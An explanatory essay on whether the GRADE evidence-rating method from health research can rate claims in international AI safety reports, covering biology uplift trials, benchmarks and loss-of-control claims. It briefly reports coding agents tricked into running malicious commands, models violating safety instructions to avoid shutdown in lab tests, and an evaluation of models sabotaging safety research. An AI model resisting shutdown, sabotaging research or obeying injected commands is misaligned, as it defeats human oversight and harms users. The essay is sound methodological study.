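# Can GRADE rate forward-looking claims about AI hazards?

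## How GRADE rates a body of evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a method for judging how much trust a body of research deserves and for moving from that judgement to a recommendation. Panels that write health guidelines use it, as do researchers who conduct systematic reviews, which gather and combine all the studies on one question. GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. International assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) must also tell governments how well the evidence supports a claim, but many of their claims concern systems that nobody has built yet. Whether GRADE could rate such claims depends on the assumptions behind each of its steps.

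According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the method began in 2000 as an informal collaboration to address the shortcomings of the grading systems then used in health care. By the group's count, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use GRADE. *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews* (Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt, 2024) names the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention among the adopters. GRADE was founded partly to end the confusion caused by many rival scales, so the group discourages "modified GRADE approaches", and anyone hoping to use the method outside health has to take that into account. In 2025 some of GRADE's developers published Core GRADE, a seven-part series in the medical journal *BMJ* that reduces the method to its essentials. The Working Group has not formally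 endorsed this version, which differs from the official one in a few places.

### The question and its outcomes

A panel first puts its question into a fixed form, PICO, which names the population, intervention, comparator and outcomes. Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) open the Core GRADE series with this step because the size of an effect can differ between groups of patients, and the question has to allow for that. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews. They ask whether people on flights of more than six hours (population) should wear compression stockings (intervention) or none (comparator), and list seven outcomes, from swollen legs to death.

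The panel then decides which outcomes matter most. Guideline developers may score each outcome from 1 to 9, as Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council advises in *Assessing certainty of evidence*. A score of 7 or more makes an outcome critical, and only critical outcomes determine the overall rating behind a recommendation. The overall rating is generally no higher than the lowest rating among the critical outcomes.

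Each outcome gets its own rating, even when the same trials supply the data. The stockings review found high-certainty evidence that stockings cut the risk of symptomless blood clots in the deep veins from about 10 per 1,000 travellers to 1 per 1,000. The evidence on clots in surface veins was of moderate certainty because the results did not rule out a small increase. The evidence on swelling was of low certainty because the trials used an unvalidated measure and the assessors knew who had worn stockings. The review could not estimate the effect on deaths because none of the 2,821 travellers died.

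### The starting level

For questions about what an intervention does, the type of study determines the starting rating. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get the treatment with people who did not, starts at low. It starts lower because the two groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome (confounding), and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for those differences.

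Under a later exception to this rule, reviewers may also start observational studies at high if they judge them with ROBINS-I, a strict tool that tests for confounding and biased selection of participants. *GRADE guidelines* (2019) argues that the tool puts randomised and non-randomised studies on a common scale and so may allow a better comparison. The exception changes little in practice. Schünemann and colleagues expect reviewers to take off two levels for the lack of randomisation anyway, and know of very few cases where a smaller deduction was right.

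A GRADE rating also depends on the question the evidence is used to answer. Eleven observational studies linked nocturia (waking at night to urinate) with a 27% higher risk of death. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt recount that reviewers rated this evidence very low for the causal question of whether treating nocturia would save lives, but moderate for whether nocturia helps to identify people at risk. Observational studies start at high for questions of association because they are the proper design for such questions. GRADE also has guidance for evidence that comes from models.

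A comparison group is not always necessary. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 went to hospital with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. The study gives high-certainty evidence of harm without any controls, but only because the rate of these events over a month without the procedure is known to be close to zero.

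### Five reasons to rate down

After setting the starting level, reviewers assess the evidence on five considerations that can change the rating, which GRADE calls domains. A serious problem in one domain usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious problem by two. The rating cannot go below "very low."

Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers did the studies, such as patients or assessors knowing which treatment a person had received, or many participants being lost before the end. Reviewers sort the studies into low and high risk and check which group contributes most to the pooled result. In a review of programmes to get young children to eat vegetables, 10 of 15 trials were at high risk and carried 69% of the weight, so the reviewers rated the evidence down. If there are enough low-risk trials, a panel can use only those instead of rating down. In three low-risk trials,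 steroids for pneumonia shortened hospital stays by one day, compared with more than four days in six high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and kept the rating.

Inconsistency means that studies of the same question give different answers and nobody can explain why. Six observational studies of breakfast cereal and mortality gave a pooled risk ratio of 0.85, meaning cereal eaters had a 15% lower risk of death. But some of the six pointed towards higher mortality, and by a standard statistic, chance could not explain 77.5% of the variation. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt lowered the rating by one level, which left the certainty of the evidence very low for a causal claim and moderate for an association. Reviewers do not lower the rating when the variation has a good explanation. For example, surgery on the carotid artery in the neck helps patients with symptoms and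 severe narrowing but seems to harm those with slight narrowing and no symptoms, so reviewers report the two groups separately.

Indirectness is a gap between what researchers studied and what the panel wants to know. It can occur in any element of the PICO question. For example, trials of a drug to prevent further heart disease are indirect evidence for heart patients in general if most of the trials enrolled people who also had diabetes. The gap is often in the outcome, because trials often measure a stand-in, such as a laboratory value, instead of the illness that patients care about. The NHMRC calls for rating down only when there is a compelling reason to think that the result would differ importantly in the case of interest.

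Imprecision is the uncertainty left by too few patients or events. Reviewers judge it from the 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies if chance is the only source of error. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Patients on the lower dose had 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. If the smallest change that matters is 10 deaths per 1,000, that interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so reviewers rate the evidence down two levels. They usually rate it down one level if the interval crosses only one of the two thresholds, 10 fewer deaths or 10 more. Reviewers also distrust very large effects from small trials, even when the interval crosses no threshold, because later trials often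 fail to reproduce them.

Publication bias arises when a study's results affect whether it is published. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable, of which 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. The journals therefore contained 48 apparently positive trials and three others. Reviewers seldom have a regulator's files to check against, so GRADE gives them only two ratings, "undetected" and "strongly suspected". They may choose the second without identifying a missing study. Core GRADE gives the example of eleven small trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, all with industry sponsors.

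### Three reasons to rate up

Observational evidence starts with a low rating, but the rating can be raised if the studies are sound. The most common reason to raise it is a large effect, because hidden differences between groups rarely produce one. A risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it two. Guyatt and colleagues consider a one-level increase appropriate for the finding that babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs.

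The second ground is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the cause goes with more of the effect. In men who had radiotherapy after prostate surgery, each additional gray (the unit of radiation dose) went with a 2% increase in survival without relapse. But a gradient can be misleading. Studies once found that the more coffee people drank, the higher their risk of pancreatic cancer. Smoking was the cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

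A third ground for rating up applies when the likely confounding would make the observed effect look smaller. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, who still die less often than the others. The difference in sickness cannot explain the benefit and has probably hidden part of it. The same reasoning can justify not rating down a trial. Trials comparing malaria treatment with and without the drug primaquine did not blind everyone involved, which would normally be a reason to rate them down. But doctors who know that a patient is taking an extra drug tend to blame it for symptoms, and the trials still found no important increase in side effects. The Working Group and Cochrane keep all three grounds, while Core GRADE keeps only the first two.

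### What the four levels mean

After these adjustments, the evidence on each outcome ends at one of four levels. The table gives the Working Group's 2013 definitions, shortened, beside the wording Core GRADE suggests for reporting an important benefit.

| Level | Definition of 2013 | Wording for readers |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate | The treatment has an important benefit |
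| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but may differ substantially | The treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially from the estimate | The treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate | It is very uncertain whether the treatment has a benefit |

Two raters can reasonably disagree about how to rate a body of evidence. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* acknowledges this and claims only that the method is transparent and reproducible. Cochrane advises that two people rate the evidence independently, then resolve their differences and record the reasons.

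A weakness of the 2013 definitions is that they seem to concern confidence in a single number, though no one expects the true effect to equal the estimate exactly and decisions rarely depend on it. Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues (2017), in *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*, therefore restated the rating as how certain one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. In their example, a patient with an irregular heartbeat would accept the bleeding risk of a blood thinner if it cut stroke risk by at least two percentage points. Whether the true cut is 2.1 points or more than 3 makes no difference to that patient's choice, because both are above the threshold.

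This remains the official definition. The 2017 guidance also sorted thresholds by how much clinical context they took into account, but users found the categories confusing, and *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) dropped them. In Core GRADE, reviewers choose one of two thresholds. The first is zero effect, which they use to judge whether the treatment has any effect. The second is the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would regard as important. With the second threshold, reviewers rate their certainty that the effect is important if the estimate exceeds it, and their certainty that there is little or no effect if the estimate falls short.

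### A worked example

In an invented example, 100 in every 1,000 people fall ill with a disease over a year without a preventive drug. Randomised trials of the drug with no other flaws give a risk ratio of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.98). With the drug, 100 × 0.80 = 80 people per 1,000 fall ill, 20 fewer than without it. The confidence interval corresponds to between 65 and 98 cases per 1,000, or between 35 and 2 fewer.

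Suppose that, given the drug's cost and side effects, a panel regards 10 fewer cases per 1,000 as the smallest reduction worth having. The estimate of 20 exceeds that threshold, so the panel rates its certainty that the reduction is important. But the interval extends down to 2, so the trials cannot rule out a reduction too small to be worth having. The panel therefore lowers the rating for imprecision from high to moderate. It lowers the rating by only one level because the interval includes no important harm.

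Other thresholds lead to other ratings of the same trials:

| Threshold (fewer cases per 1,000) | What the panel rates | Is the threshold inside the interval of 2 to 35? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | That the drug reduces cases at all | No | High |
| 10 | That the reduction is important | Yes | Moderate |
| 25 | That the reduction is too small to matter | Yes | Moderate |

The rating depends on the baseline risk as well as the threshold. In a population where only 20 people per 1,000 fall ill, the same risk ratio gives 4 fewer cases, with an interval from 0.4 to 7. The whole interval lies below the threshold of 10, so the panel can have high certainty that the drug makes no important difference. This is why GRADE uses absolute numbers to judge whether an effect is important.

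The same thing happens in real reviews. Trials of steroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52 fewer. Guyatt and colleagues show that a reviewer who sets the threshold at 10 fewer deaths per 1,000 rates the evidence down for imprecision, while one who sets it at 5 does not.

### Certainty, size and strength

Evidence rated high certainty can show that a treatment has little or no effect. Hultcrantz and colleagues discuss nine trials, with about 28,000 patients, that compared longer and shorter courses of two anti-clotting drugs after the insertion of a coronary stent. The longer course made no difference to strokes, and the estimate was precise, with an interval from 2 fewer to 2 more per 1,000 patients a year. Evidence from a small, badly run trial can be rated low or very low even if the trial reports a very large benefit.

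After rating the certainty of the evidence, a panel judges how strong its recommendation should be. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) covers this step. A recommendation is for or against an option and is either strong or weak (some panels say "conditional"). The panel weighs all the critical outcomes together. In the stent example, the longer course prevented 8 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year but caused 6 serious bleeds and 2 deaths. If a bleed counts the same as a heart attack and a death counts five times as much, the harm is 6 + 10 = 16 against a benefit of 8, so the panel recommends against the longer course. High or moderate certainty and a wide margin between benefit and harm lead to a strong recommendation. Low certainty or a narrow margin generally leads to a weak one, although panels sometimes make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence.

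The separation is incomplete because the panel's values influence its choice of threshold, which affects the certainty rating. In another example from Hultcrantz and colleagues, a drug lowers the risk of stroke by 1.3 percentage points, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.0. If the drug is safe and cheap, a reduction of 0.5 points justifies its use, and certainty is high because the whole interval lies above that threshold. If the drug also causes heart attacks, the panel may require a reduction of at least 1 point. That threshold falls within the interval, so certainty drops to moderate even though the stroke data are the same. Cost can also change the threshold. The drug ticagrelor may prevent one death a year among 100 patients who have had a heart attack. A rich country might have high certainty that this benefit justifies paying for the drug. A poor country, where the same money could save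 more lives elsewhere, might require a reduction ten times as large, and could then have high certainty from the same evidence that the benefit is too small.

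## What AI assessments claim, and which claims GRADE can rate

Two international assessments now advise governments on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause. One is the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. The series grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report covers "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, and makes no policy recommendations.

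The United Nations has its own assessment, written by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The General Assembly created this standing panel in 2025, its 40 members first met in March 2026, and it published a preliminary report that July. The panel's task is to document the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks, including what scientists disagree about, but not military uses. The two assessments are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other. Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late.

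### How the assessments express certainty

Bengio and colleagues state their certainty in ordinary words. They write that general-purpose AI "will likely" automate many cognitive tasks, and that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyberspace. For the years to 2030, they call it plausible that progress slows, that it continues at its current rate, and that it speeds up dramatically. Because they use the same word for all three outcomes, readers can't tell from it which is more probable. Neither the introduction nor the account of the review process defines a scale for comparing "likely" with "plausible".

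The authors do explain what kinds of evidence they have. Some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have "robust empirical evidence" behind them. For others, particularly those that may come with future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. GRADE reviewers also begin with the type of study, but then rate the evidence for each outcome.

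The series has been moving towards more explicit judgements, at least in intention. In the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, Bengio (2024) expected the next report to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular studies were. The interim report also includes a dissent from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the advisory panel, who thought the general tone too negative.

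The preliminary report of the UN Panel has no scale of confidence or likelihood. The Panel's members present the text as a broad consensus and add that no member has to endorse every point. They also list questions they cannot yet answer with confidence, including whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, how AI will change the labour market, how much it helps non-state groups misuse biology and chemistry, and whether governance instruments work.

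In effect, this gives readers two levels, findings and gaps, but it is hard to tell how the Panel drew the line between them. The list of gaps omits loss of control over AI, though nobody has yet observed such a loss. The members offer the list only as examples, so the omission may mean little.

### Calls for a published method

On 8 July, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden criticised the Panel in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the Panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but that its members smoothed over their differences. They want the Panel to publish how it assesses evidence, what counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions, and to use calibrated confidence language so that readers can see how strong the evidence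 is for each position.

The critics also object to where the evidence comes from. The Panel warns that AI companies design many of the safety tests of their own systems, but then relies heavily on benchmark scores and trend estimates from developers, or from groups close to them, without saying how it corrects for this. The complaint seems fair, because a GRADE reviewer who suspected the source of a study would have to say so and record whether it lowered the rating. However, the Panel had about three months to write the report, which it calls preliminary, and a method may follow. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

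Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and member of the Safety Report's writing group, made a related argument before the Panel existed. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), he argues that AI policy has ways of producing evidence and a few ways of bringing it together, but no way of forming scientific consensus. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to provide one, modeled on the UN's climate panel. He notes that other fields have more mature ways of deciding which evidence is credible, and names GRADE as the system public health uses to score evidence.

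Bommasani says the score determines whether evidence is eligible for use in policy. GRADE panels, by contrast, rate all the evidence they have gathered on an outcome, and they can still make a recommendation when certainty is low. He does not propose using GRADE for AI.

The Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed. It judges them by their originality, their impact, and their openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. These criteria determine which sources the report includes, whereas a GRADE rating is a measure of how sure readers can be of a claim, given all the sources on it.

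Bommasani also reports the criticism that experts who seek consensus in climate assessments tend to concentrate on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, because they can agree on those, and may play down extreme possibilities. GRADE could have the same bias because it rates only estimates.

### Four kinds of claim

Whether GRADE can rate a claim depends on what kind of claim it is. The two assessments make four kinds of claim: a measured effect of AI on people, a measured capability or behaviour of an existing model, a projected capability of future models, and a harm that depends on systems not yet built. The table rewrites one claim of each kind as a GRADE question. No published scale seems to apply GRADE to AI hazards, so this classification and the wording of the questions are inferences from how GRADE works in health.

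| | Effect on people | Existing capability | Projected capability | Harm from future systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An AI tutor lowers students' grades | The best models answer about 95% of a set of PhD-level science questions | AI agents will soon do software tasks that take people weeks | People lose control of highly autonomous AI |
| Population | Undergraduates at a US university | No people, only test questions | Models that nobody has trained | All of humanity |
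| Intervention | Access to the tutor | The model | Further development | Use of such systems |
| Comparator | The same courses without the tutor | Older models or human experts, if anyone tested them | Today's models | A world without such systems |
| Outcome | Final grades | Share of correct answers | Length of task completed | Loss of control |
| Estimate | 0.37 standard deviations lower | About 95% | A trend carried forward | None |

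### Effects on people

The tutor claim comes from *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, in which Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely grades vary. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, which was significant only at the 10% level. A GRADE reviewer could easily assess this question. The evidence would start with a high rating, and the reviewer would then have to decide how to treat the weaker result.

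There are now enough such studies to form a body of evidence. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counted 52 papers with causal designs on generative AI in education by its November review, up from 20 in March. The reviewers warn against generalising the findings across American schools, a concern GRADE would treat as indirectness.

Even for claims of this kind, an assessment can leave out the most important number. The UN Panel describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Those who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, and those with an AI tutor that gave guided hints did 127% better. When the researchers later assessed the students, those who had relied on the standard chatbot underperformed. The Panel doesn't say by how much, although lasting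 skill is presumably what schools care about. A GRADE summary would need the size of that difference and its confidence interval.

Observational studies also fit the form, so GRADE can rate them. The Panel reports that employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show effects near zero. The population is workers, the exposure is a job that AI can partly do, and the comparator is a less exposed job. GRADE would start this evidence at low certainty, because exposed and unexposed workers may differ in other ways that affect hiring. The reviewer would also want to know why the US and Danish results differ.

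### Capabilities and behaviour of existing models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers test models. GPQA Diamond, for example, tests PhD-level scientific reasoning, and the best models' scores on it rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% by mid-2026. A score is an estimate, and a statistician can put an interval around it. But a benchmark has no human participants who could experience an outcome. The questions take the place of the population, and test authors rarely draw them at random from a defined larger set. A reviewer could therefore be highly certain of the 95% score without learning anything about whether the model will harm anyone.

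Many capability claims also describe extremes rather than averages. The UN Panel notes that attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, where 84% is the worst result. GRADE reviewers normally pool results into a typical effect, which could hide the worst case that a defender needs to know about.

Other claims need no rate. According to the Panel, an AI model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, in code that automated testing tools had run 5 million times. One such discovery is enough to show that a model can find flaws like these. The closest parallel in GRADE is the colonoscopy study, which needed no control group because serious bleeding is so rare without the procedure. Here the years of unsuccessful searching serve as the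 comparison, so a reviewer could be very sure that the model found what earlier methods had missed. But a few successes don't show how often the model searches and finds nothing.

Some capability claims come with a comparator. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, after bringing in advanced models, they fixed 423, which is 14 to 21 times as many. This before-and-after comparison is observational, so it starts at low certainty. A ratio far above 5 can raise the rating by two levels if nothing else, such as the number of engineers looking for bugs, changed at the same time.

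Claims about how models behave are harder to fit into GRADE. The Panel writes that in laboratory settings AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The comparator could be the same system in the same scenario without the threat of shutdown, which an experimenter can easily arrange. The difficulty is the population, which should be the situations in which a deployed system might act this way. Experimenters write their scenarios themselves instead of sampling them from real use, so without further argument the frequency they measure applies only to those scenarios.

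### Projected capabilities

The projection in the table is based on a measured trend. The UN Panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If this continues, the Panel writes, AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies task length by 2^(24/7), or about 11, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 2^6, or 64. Much of this gap comes from the choice of which past data to extend, since in the Panel's own chart the doubling time shortens from 6.6 months to 4.6 after October 2024. The range from 11 to 64 does not measure chance the way a confidence interval does. Both figures also assume that the trend will continue.

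A projection supplies a number, and today's models can serve as the comparator, but the population is missing because nobody can test a model that does not exist. GRADE's starting levels are for studies of the thing in question. A projection is not such a study, though GRADE's guidance on evidence from modelling may help.

Forecasts raise a similar problem. The Panel reports that in a survey of economists and other experts, the median respondent expected AI to add about 1.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth by 2030. The exposure, comparator and outcome are clear enough, but the figure summarizes what people expect. It bears on likelihood, the probability that something will happen, which is different from the certainty of the evidence behind that probability.

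### Harms from systems not yet built

Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judge that current systems lack the capabilities to pose this risk. The claim still fits the PICO form, and only the final row is blank in the last column of the table.

Health reviewers also encounter outcomes with no events. None of the 2,821 travellers in the compression stockings trials died, so the review could not estimate the effect of stockings on deaths. The trials still provided evidence about the risk of death. If that risk had been 1 in 1,000, a group that size would have had no deaths only about 6% of the time, so the risk was probably no higher than that. When nobody has been exposed, every risk from 0 to 100% fits the data equally well.

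### The hazard claim that fits GRADE best

One claim in the assessments is that language models, AI systems that work with text, help untrained people do laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon. This claim is about a possible catastrophe and also has evidence from a randomised trial. Researchers call the improvement people get from access to AI "uplift".

In the summer of 2025, the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. The assessors did not know who had used a model. The main outcome, registered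 in advance, was completion of all three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

A GRADE reviewer would first turn this into absolute numbers. Without language models, 66 people per 1,000 complete the tasks. The estimate with them is 14 fewer, with an interval from 50 fewer to 107 more. The rating starts at high because the study is a randomised trial. If a panel decides that a change of 10 per 1,000 in either direction would matter, the interval includes both an important decrease and an important increase, so the reviewer takes off two levels for imprecision. That leaves certainty at low before the reviewer considers the other domains.

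With a higher threshold, the same trial supports a firmer conclusion. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors mentions 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find. If a panel chose that as its threshold (150 per 1,000), the whole interval would lie below it. The panel could then be fairly sure that models of mid-2025 gave novices a smaller uplift than that on these tasks. Some caution would still be needed, because only nine people completed the core tasks and the figure of 66 per 1,000 rests on five of them.

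The trial was too small for its purpose because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it also included the possibility of no effect. A GRADE reviewer would probably give more weight to the outcome that the researchers had registered.

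The measured effect depends heavily on the choice of outcome. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices with and without language models, but on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This interval does not overlap with the one from the laboratory trial, although the comparator is the same. GRADE rates the two outcomes separately, and accuracy at a computer is a stand-in for being able to do the laboratory work.

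The UN Panel does not separate the computer-based and laboratory results. It writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but adds that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The claim about expertise fits the computer-based result much better than the laboratory one, and rating each outcome separately would have made that clear to readers.

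Any rating of the laboratory trial also applies only to the models the participants used. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reports from the participants' transcripts that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that models of 2026 were more accurate. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also leaves out experts, whose uplift METR expects to be much harder to test.

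### Claims without an estimate

GRADE can rate the laboratory trial because the trial produced a risk ratio, which is an estimate of an effect. Every step of GRADE applies to such an estimate. All five reasons to rate down are doubts about an estimate, and the reasons to rate up also depend on one.

These steps cannot be applied to many hazard claims. For example, the UN Panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gives neither the probability of such an outcome nor how much AI changes that probability. The glossary of the 2024 interim report by Bengio and other contributors defines AI risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. By that definition, saying that something may happen does not specify the size of a risk.

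Rating all such claims "very low" would be misleading, because in GRADE that rating means there is an estimate and the true effect probably differs from it substantially. The stockings review gave no number for deaths, not even a very uncertain one, and reported that the effect could not be estimated.

The estimate does not have to be exact, and some hazard claims that sound vague fit the method quite well. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That is a claim about the unfavourable end of an interval. In GRADE's terms, the developers were not certain enough that the uplift fell below a threshold that mattered. A panel could work with a claim in that form if somebody had run tests that gave an interval.

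### Recasting a hazard as an exposure

A defender of GRADE could reply that the estimate is missing only because the claims are badly worded. GRADE covers harmful exposures as well as treatments, as in the studies of babies who slept on their fronts, so one could treat AI as the exposure and ask how much it raises the rate of the harm. AI researchers already reason in a similar way, using a comparator. Bommasani quotes the 2025 edition of the Safety Report on a high-level consensus that the risks of more open AI should be judged by "marginal" risk, which means the risk added to what would exist anyway.

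The reply works well when people already have the exposure. The UN Panel links chatbots that flatter and agree with their users to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and mentions lawsuits over suicides among minors and adults. These cases can be recast as a question about an exposure that a study could answer, namely whether young people who use AI companions harm themselves more often than similar young people who do not. The cases alone cannot settle this because self-harm also happens without chatbots, so the shortcut in the colonoscopy study is not available. Observational evidence would start at low certainty, but GRADE could rate it, and the recast claim shows which study is missing.

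The shortcut does seem to work for sexualised deepfakes of children. The Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated this way. Few such images would exist without the technology, so a good survey of how many children have been targeted comes close to measuring the technology's effect.

Biological weapons are a harder case. Recasting the claim leads to the novice trial, which has a clear population and comparator but measured completed laboratory tasks, whereas the harm is an attack. How much AI adds also depends on the baseline risk. If the upper end of the trial's interval, 2.62, held for whole attempts to make a weapon, and 1 attempt in 1,000 would succeed without AI, then AI would add 1.6 successes per 1,000 attempts. If only 1 in a million would succeed without AI, it would add 1.6 per million. Nobody knows the baseline, how many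 people would try, or whether AI would change that number. Hong and colleagues also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The trial therefore gives an estimate for one step towards an attack, and estimates for the others depend on judgement.

The reply helps much less with loss of control. The comparator is easy, since people cannot lose control of highly autonomous AI in a world that has none. (A government might prefer a different comparator, such as the same systems with stricter safeguards, which would be a different question.) However, better wording cannot supply the rate of loss of control where such systems are in use, because they are not in use anywhere.

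The defender's last option is to use today's models as evidence about future ones. Experiments in which models resist shutdown do have results, and an experimenter can assign the threat of shutdown at random. GRADE would treat the distance between those experiments and the real question as indirectness, which usually lowers a rating by two levels at most, so a randomised experiment with no other flaw would end at low. The novice trial above received the same rating for imprecision alone, although it measured real people doing something close to the task in question. If the two can receive the same rating, the usual deduction for indirectness is probably too small for evidence about systems that nobody has built.

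## Risk of bias and selective reporting in AI tests

An AI test can give the wrong answer even about the model tested, before anyone extends the result to future systems. GRADE deals with this in two domains, risk of bias and publication bias. Both apply to AI tests as much as to drug trials, but health reviewers' checklists assume the subjects are patients. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai et al., 2026) reports that no standard tool exists for judging bias in machine-learning papers, so Mai and colleagues had to build their own for a review dated November 2026.

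### What the health checks become

The existing checks need no change for experiments on people. For example, a reviewer could assess the laboratory trial of novices just like a drug trial. When the subject is a model, each check has the same purpose, but the reviewer has to ask a different question. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from those purposes and is not a published standard.

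| Check | Problem in a drug trial | What to check in a test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Patients who get the drug differ from those who do not | Did the models have the same questions, tools and computing budget, over repeated runs? |
| Blinding | People who know the treatment report or judge outcomes differently | Could graders tell which model wrote an answer, and could the model tell that it was in a test? |
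| Missing data | Patients who drop out differ from those who stay | How many runs ended in a refusal, a crash or an exhausted budget? |
| Selective outcomes | Researchers report the outcomes that came out well | Did the testers fix the tests, settings and scoring rules before they started? |

Randomisation matters less here than in medicine because a tester can run the same model twice on the same task and change one thing, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. But a model often answers the same question differently from one run to the next, and 75% of the studies with experiments in the review by Mai and colleagues gave no repeated runs or other measure of that variation. The reviewers also rated 12% of the studies at high risk of bias from unfair comparisons between methods, mostly because the new method had an advantage, such as a larger budget, that the comparison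 ignored.

Refusals in AI tests are the closest equivalent to patients dropping out of a clinical trial. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They report no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, frequently refused to take part. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and sabotages 4 of the other 40. Its sabotage rate is 4% of all tasks and 10% of the tasks it attempted. If a user can get past the refusals by rewording the request, the 10% figure is more relevant, and even that is too low if the model refused the tasks it was most likely to sabotage.

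### Test answers in the training data

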